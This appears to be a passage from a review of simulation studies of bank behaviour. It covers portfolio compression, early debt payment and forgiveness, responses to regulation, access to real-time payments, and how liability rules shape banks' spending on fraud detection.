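|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,383 | 1,216 | 6,167 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3,969 | 500 | 3,469 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5,412 | 590 | 4,814 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1,646 | 90 | 1,544 | 12 |
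| 0.7 | 2,890 | 234 | 2,629 | 27 |
| 1 | 395 | 22 | 359 | 14 |

In at least 83% of these networks at every recovery rate, compression left the surviving banks richer without saving any bank from failure. New failures are rare, but their share rises from zero at a recovery rate of 0.1 to 3.5% at full recovery. The table excludes networks where the vote lowered equity, so it cannot show how often compression harmed the network by both measures.

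A share of optimal equity near 1 is weaker evidence of good decisions than it seems. If compressing and not compressing lead to the same total equity, the share is 1 however the banks vote. In the five-bank example with a recovery rate of 0.8, even the worse decision scores 14/14.8, or 0.95. Mayo's results suggest that the choice often mattered little. At a recovery rate of 0.5, the banks rejected 88% of compressions and still scored close to 1, yet Mayo concludes that banks compress less often than would be best for the network. Both findings can hold only if the missed compressions would have added little equity on average. It would be useful to compare the vote with always refusing, but Mayo reports the share only for the vote.

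The results also depend on how failed banks' equity is counted. *A Strategic Analysis of Prepayments in Financial Credit Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, without default costs, total equity always equals total outside assets. The proof counts a failed bank's equity as zero, so no vote could change total equity at full recovery, yet Mayo lists 395 networks where it rose. Mayo's printed formula sets no floor at zero, so the simulations probably counted failed banks' unpaid debts as negative equity. With that formula, total equity in the five-bank example would be 4 without compression and 0.8 with it, which reverses the ranking.

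Mayo concludes that banks should question the habit of accepting every proposal just to simplify their balance sheets. The game only partly supports this, because a bank's payoff leaves out the main reasons real banks have for accepting, which are a simpler balance sheet and lower capital costs. The counts of failures and equity gains also compare the vote only with no compression at all, so they do not show whether voting is better for the network than automatic acceptance.

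Banks also play the game only once, so they cannot learn from their debtors' past payments. All debts have the same interest rate and fall due together, and the model leaves out derivatives, which are mostly what banks compress. Mayo says that informing policy directly would require a closer look at what real banks know when they decide.

### Paying early or forgiving a debt

Banks have other ways to remove debts before default costs apply. Zhou and colleagues studied one, in which a borrower pays a debt early and in full from its outside assets. In their example, the recovery rate is 0.5, and firm 1 has 4 units but will fail whatever it does. If it waits, its failure brings down firms 2 and 3. If it pays its 4 units to firm 2 early, firms 2 and 3 survive, and firm 3 can pay firm 1 the full 8 that it owes. This raises firm 1's total assets from about 7.1 to 8.

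Paying a debt early helps the payer only if it is insolvent and enough of the money returns to it through a cycle of debts. Zhou and colleagues simulated firms that chose among nine rules and found an equilibrium in which firms sometimes paid early and were better off in total than if none had. Firms paid early less often as the recovery rate rose, and never did so at full recovery.

These results depend on what a failing firm tries to maximize. Zhou and colleagues' simulated firms maximize total assets, so even an insolvent one benefits from collecting more. If firms maximize only equity, an insolvent firm gets zero either way, and any pattern of early payments is an equilibrium, including the best and some that are arbitrarily bad. Similarly, in Mayo's game, a bank that expects to fail has no stake in the vote, even if other banks' survival depends on it.

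Creditors can also forgive part of a struggling bank's debt, but each prefers that another creditor do it. *Selfishly Cancelling Debts Can Reduce Systemic Risk* (Tong, De Keijzer and Ventre, 2024) gives the example of a bank that has 1 unit and owes 1 to each of two creditors. If the bank fails, default costs take 20% of its assets and each creditor gets 0.4. If both creditors halve their claims, the bank survives and each gets 0.5. But if only one creditor forgives debt, that creditor must give up its whole claim to save the bank, while the other collects 1.

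In Tong and colleagues' simulations, 10 large banks in a network of 100 could forgive debts. Their choices reduced systemic risk, but relatively few took part. Compression avoids this kind of free riding because no bank gives up a claim unless every bank on the cycle does. But any bank on the cycle can then block a cancellation that would help the rest.

### Choosing which cycles to cancel

Someone who can see the whole network could select the compressions that do the most good, rather than follow a general policy of accepting or refusing them. Charoenwong and van Vliet find that canceling as much debt as possible is generally not the best way to reduce systemic risk. Veraart and Zhang (2025), in *Post-trade netting and contagion*, identify conditions under which compression and a related service reduce the risk from missed payments on derivatives, and show that both can do harm when those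 conditions fail.

Csáji and colleagues proved that finding the compression that leaves the fewest banks insolvent is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Deciding whether any compression can save a particular bank is also NP-hard. However, there is a fast way to check whether some compression would limit the failures to at most one bank.

For the general problem, they wrote an optimization program that can cancel a cycle in full, in part or not at all. It also handles banks that must pay some classes of creditors before others, although the simulations use ordinary proportional payment. They compared the program with no compression and with a simple procedure that cancels every cycle it finds.

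In the networks sampled from Romanian invoices, the simple procedure never prevented more than one failure, while the optimizer could prevent many more. In randomly generated networks with many cycles, doing nothing led to the most failures, the simple procedure to considerably fewer, and the optimizer to far fewer still. This is some evidence for accepting compressions in densely connected markets when the alternative is to refuse them all. The failed banks in these simulations recovered 40% to 80% of their outside assets and 60% to 90% of incoming payments, so compression helped even when recovery rates were not very low. But Csáji and colleagues had to invent the companies' outside assets, which the invoices do not record, so the Romanian results do not measure how many real failures compression would prevent.

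The optimizer also uses data that Mayo's voters lack on what each bank has available to pay its debts. In practice, getting this data would mean compressing after a shock. Schuldenzucker (2019) argued in *Portfolio Compression* that banks' incentives then match the public interest, since the banks are already obliged to pay their creditors. But the optimizer would have to run during the crisis, and it often reached its one-hour time limit on networks of more than 100 banks.

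## Do banks' private choices need a rule?

When banks' separate choices serve customers or other banks badly, a government can leave the choices to them, require the same service or practice of every bank, or make banks pay for the losses. Mayo's studies of payments and fraud test all three approaches. Her simulated banks give nearly everyone access to faster payments without any rule, but they spend nothing on stopping fraud in those payments unless they have to pay for the losses.

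### How banks respond to rules

Banks may respond to a new rule in ways that defeat it. Economists can therefore misjudge the rule if their model assumes that people will behave as they did before, a problem they call the Lucas critique.

Cheng (2020), in *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation*, used EGTA to work out how banks would adapt to the Basel rules, the international standards for the capital that banks hold against their risks. In models of an asset market and a debt market, Cheng found that the rules were largely beneficial for financial stability once banks had adapted. Critics had called the rules too simple and even counterproductive.

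*Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* offers a plausible mechanism for the critics' view. It simulates a market in which investors buy assets with borrowed money. Compared with a simple cap on borrowing, the Basel II rules lowered the risk of default when investors borrowed little but raised it when they borrowed heavily. The rules forced investors to do more buying and selling at the same time to reduce their borrowing, which can destabilize the market. Cheng's result comes from different models, so it does not rule out this danger.

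Firms can also adapt to a rule in ways that undermine it. Cheng examined US regulations that let firms trade permits to pollute. Trading made it cheaper to reduce emissions, as regulators intended, but firms also used the trades to coordinate price increases for consumers.

Mayo's three payment studies concern spillovers between banks more than the stability of the whole system. They include only three or four banks. These banks give one another unlimited credit and never become insolvent, so a loss at one cannot spread to its creditors as it can in the compression game. Mayo also had to choose the payoffs by judgment.

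### Access to real-time payments

A real-time payment reaches the receiver immediately, at any hour, while an ordinary payment can take from a few hours to several days. In some systems, including Faster Payments in the United Kingdom, the banks settle with each other later, in batches. If the sender's account is short at that point, the sender's bank must cover the difference, because the receiver already has the money.

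Mayo asked which customers banks would allow to take this risk with the bank's money. In the model, three banks serve 225 customers, who attempt about 32,400 payments of up to 100 units each. Customers start with an average deposit of 1,000 units, though most have less. About half of the customers accept only real-time payments, so senders without access to the service cannot pay them.

Each bank sets the initial deposit a customer needs to send real-time payments. It can admit everyone, admit nobody, or require 25%, 50%, 100% or 200% of the average deposit. Customers choose among the banks that would give them access. A bank's payoff is half the value of the initial deposits it attracts, plus 2% of the value of the real-time payments it handles, minus the overdrafts it covers.

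The 16 versions of the game differ in how often banks settle and how often customers check their balances before paying. In equilibrium, at least 90% of customers have access in every version. Banks admit more customers when customers check their balances more often and when ordinary payments are slower, which makes the faster service more valuable. If customers check 75% of the time, every bank admits everyone.

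Mayo then compared these equilibria with a rule that gives everyone access to real-time payments and with a system that has none. Without real-time payments, only 32% of attempted payments succeed on average. More payments succeed under universal access than in equilibrium, except where the two coincide. Under universal access, overdrafts also make up the same or a slightly smaller share of real-time payments, and banks cover a slightly smaller part of each.

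According to Mayo, the shortfall occurs because no single bank wants to bear the risk of admitting all its own customers. A bank that admits everyone also gets the customers that other banks reject. A threshold of 25% excludes about 50 of the 225 customers, and those 50 start with only about 120 units each on average. If two banks set this threshold and the third admits everyone, all 50 go to the third bank. Under Mayo's payoffs, each of them is worth at most about 205 units to that bank, with 60 coming from the deposit and 145 from handling about 144 payments. Covering four average-sized payments in full would wipe out that gain.

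If all three banks admitted everyone, each would have only about 17 of these customers. But any one bank could then set a threshold and leave its 17 to the other two. Customers lose access only when all three banks exclude them. If each bank independently set the 25% threshold half the time, that would happen one time in eight, and average access would be about 97%. Access can therefore stay this wide even though individual banks often restrict it.

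A mandate would prevent banks from leaving risky customers to their competitors, and Mayo suggests that a mandate or additional incentives may be necessary. However, the case for a mandate is modest, because it would extend access to at most 10% of customers and change nothing where customers usually check their balances. Prompting people to check before they pay might therefore achieve much the same result.

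It is also unclear whether banks as a group would earn more. Banks compete for a fixed total of deposits, so they can gain as a group only by handling more payments or covering fewer overdrafts. Mayo reports overdrafts as a share of payments, and a smaller share of a larger number of payments could still cost more in total. However, the payoffs count every covered overdraft as a complete loss, although real banks can recover much of the money through fees. That assumption makes the simulated banks more cautious than real ones might be.

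The benefit to customers depends heavily on the assumption that half of them refuse ordinary payments. Mayo later ran a small experiment in which 10 customers chose which payments to accept. All 10 accepted both kinds, even though an ordinary payment was worth 30% less to them. If real customers are equally flexible, excluding some senders from the faster service would block far fewer payments.

### Fraud moves to the weaker bank

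The effect of requiring every bank to follow the same practice depends on whether banks differ in ability. Payment card fraud cost $33.45 billion worldwide in 2022, and the banks that issued the cards bore most of the loss. They already have a reason to look for fraud, but each check costs money.

In Mayo's card-fraud game, two strong banks have detectors that classify 75% to 90% of payments correctly, and two weak banks have detectors that classify only 50% to 65% correctly. Each bank chooses a rule for deciding which payments to check. It pays for each check, each fraud it misses and each honest payment it cancels. A single fraudster chooses how often to make fraudulent payments and how large to make them, and in equilibrium always makes frequent payments of 600 to 1,000 units.

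After a failed attempt, the fraudster picks a new victim, usually at the bank where it has succeeded most often. As a result, it aims fewer than 10% of its attempts at the strong banks. When a check costs 0.1 or 1 unit, all the banks check most payments. When a check costs 2 units, the strong banks check only a few, because the weak banks draw most of the fraud. The weak banks check most payments at every price.

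The size of this shift depends partly on how Mayo programmed the fraudster. After each failure, it returns to its most successful bank with a fixed probability of 70%. Her later game of fraud in real-time payments gives this assumption some support. In that game, the fraudster could choose the bank with the loosest limits instead, but in equilibrium it relied mainly on past success.

Mayo also tested a rule that forces every bank to check every payment.

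| Outcome | Banks choose what to check | Banks check every payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's success rate | 38% | 28% |
| Total fraud (units) | 23,083 | 18,051 |
| Customers who face attempted fraud | 17% | 20% |

Total fraud falls by about 22%, but more customers face an attempt because the fraudster moves to another victim whenever a bank stops an attempt. The strong banks' costs rise in almost every version of the game, while the weak banks' costs fall slightly.

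The weak banks gain from the rule, but they could not have checked every payment without it, because none of the 12 strategies in the game involves doing so. Under the most vigilant strategy, Mayo's formula gives a payment of 800 units only an 83% chance of a check. Part of the improvement in the table therefore comes from an option the banks never had, and that part is not evidence that their interests conflict with the public's.

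The conflict is clearer for the strong banks and arises when checks are expensive. The game allows at most 4,320 payments, so checking them all costs up to 432 units at the lowest price and up to 8,640 at the highest. The weak banks would pay much of that cost even without the rule. Still, the rule adds most to the banks' costs at the price where the strong banks would otherwise stop checking, and it reduces fraud by only about 5,000 units on average.

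Universal checking also cancels honest payments, a harm the table leaves out. Mayo assumes that a detector is equally accurate on honest and fraudulent payments, so a weak bank cancels 35% to 50% of the honest payments it checks. Canceling an honest payment of 500 units costs the bank no more than 7 units, while missing a fraud of the same size costs it 500. The bank therefore has good reason to keep using a detector its customers would find intolerable. A rule requiring better detectors might do more good than one requiring more checks, but the banks in this game cannot improve their detectors.

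### Who pays for fraud in real-time payments

Speed makes fraud harder to stop. Mayo notes that manual reviews take 5 to 10 minutes on average, while a real-time payment with immediate settlement takes about 10 seconds. Fraud rose by 132% in the year the United Kingdom introduced Faster Payments, although no separate figures exist for fraud within the service.

Mayo used a game with four banks, 200 customers and one fraudster to test how banks respond to liability. To defend against fraud, each bank can cap the size of real-time payments at one of several levels up to 1,000 units, the largest payment in the game, and can spend 0, 1,000 or 3,000 units on a detector. Banks always pay in full for fraud in ordinary payments, but Mayo varied their liability for fraud in real-time payments.

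| Banks' share of real-time fraud losses | Banks' response | Fraudster's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | No cap and no detection | Attempts only real-time payments |
| Half | Usually a cap or detection, to avoid the cost of the other | Attempts only real-time payments unless banks use both defenses |
| All | Both defenses more likely, with more spending on good detectors | Turns to any type of payment when banks use both defenses |

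The share of customers who accept only real-time payments made little difference. Even fully liable banks never set a cap below 600, partly because customers prefer banks whose caps are high enough for them. An average customer's deposit of 10,000 units adds 5,000 to a bank's payoff, which is more than the price of the best detector.

The result for banks with no liability follows almost directly from Mayo's assumptions. Such a bank loses nothing when a fraudster robs its customers through real-time payments, and the customers never leave, so detection only costs it money. Real banks might protect customers to keep their business or protect the bank's reputation. But the result identifies the incentive that liability provides, and in the equilibria, liability for half the loss is enough to make banks act.

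Mayo finds that the banks' defenses reduce the fraudster's success much more than they reduce the success of customers' payments. But the defenses may still disrupt customers considerably. Even the best detector for real-time payments is right only 72% to 81% of the time, so it wrongly cancels 19% to 28% of honest payments. And as the banks block more fraud, the fraudster tries more accounts. At least a third of customers become victims in every version of the game, and up to 80% do when defenses are strictest.

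Liability could also conflict with a mandate for unrestricted access, because the mandate would remove the cap. A liable bank that has neither a cap nor detection, and can adopt only one, does best with a cap of 800. However, banks gain more from adding detection to an existing cap than from adding a cap to existing detection. This suggests, if anything, that liable banks could manage without caps as long as they could buy good detectors, although Mayo treats it as evidence of how important caps are.

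Banks would probably not need a mandate to start offering real-time payments. The largest gains Mayo measured in this game came when a bank started offering them, even with a low cap and some liability for fraud.

### Sharing the loss with customers

Customers bear the fraud losses that banks do not cover. Mayo studied how customers respond to this risk in a smaller game with 10 customers, two banks and a fraudster. Each customer sets a limit on real-time payments from their account, which also applies to a fraudster who gains access to the account. Customers either refuse real-time payments or use them without any limit.

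When customers bear the whole loss, they use real-time payments only if the banks have bought the best detectors. But banks that bear none of the loss buy no detectors. Together, the two games imply that putting the whole loss on customers could leave the service unused.

Customers who bear half the loss are still willing to use real-time payments, especially if banks invest in detection. Banks also tolerate some liability before they restrict the service. When banks bear a quarter of the loss, there is an equilibrium in which they set no caps and buy no detectors. Mayo therefore suggests that banks and customers could share the loss.

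An even split of the loss between banks and customers has the best support, because Mayo tested it both in a game where customers choose and in one where banks choose. Under that split, customers remain willing to pay in real time, and banks begin to defend them. A smaller share for banks would keep the service unrestricted but might leave customers unprotected, and Mayo did not test whether customers would accept three-quarters of the loss. Each game also holds the other side's behavior fixed. If both sides chose in a single game, customers might leave a bank with poor detection, which would give banks a reason to invest in detection even without liability.
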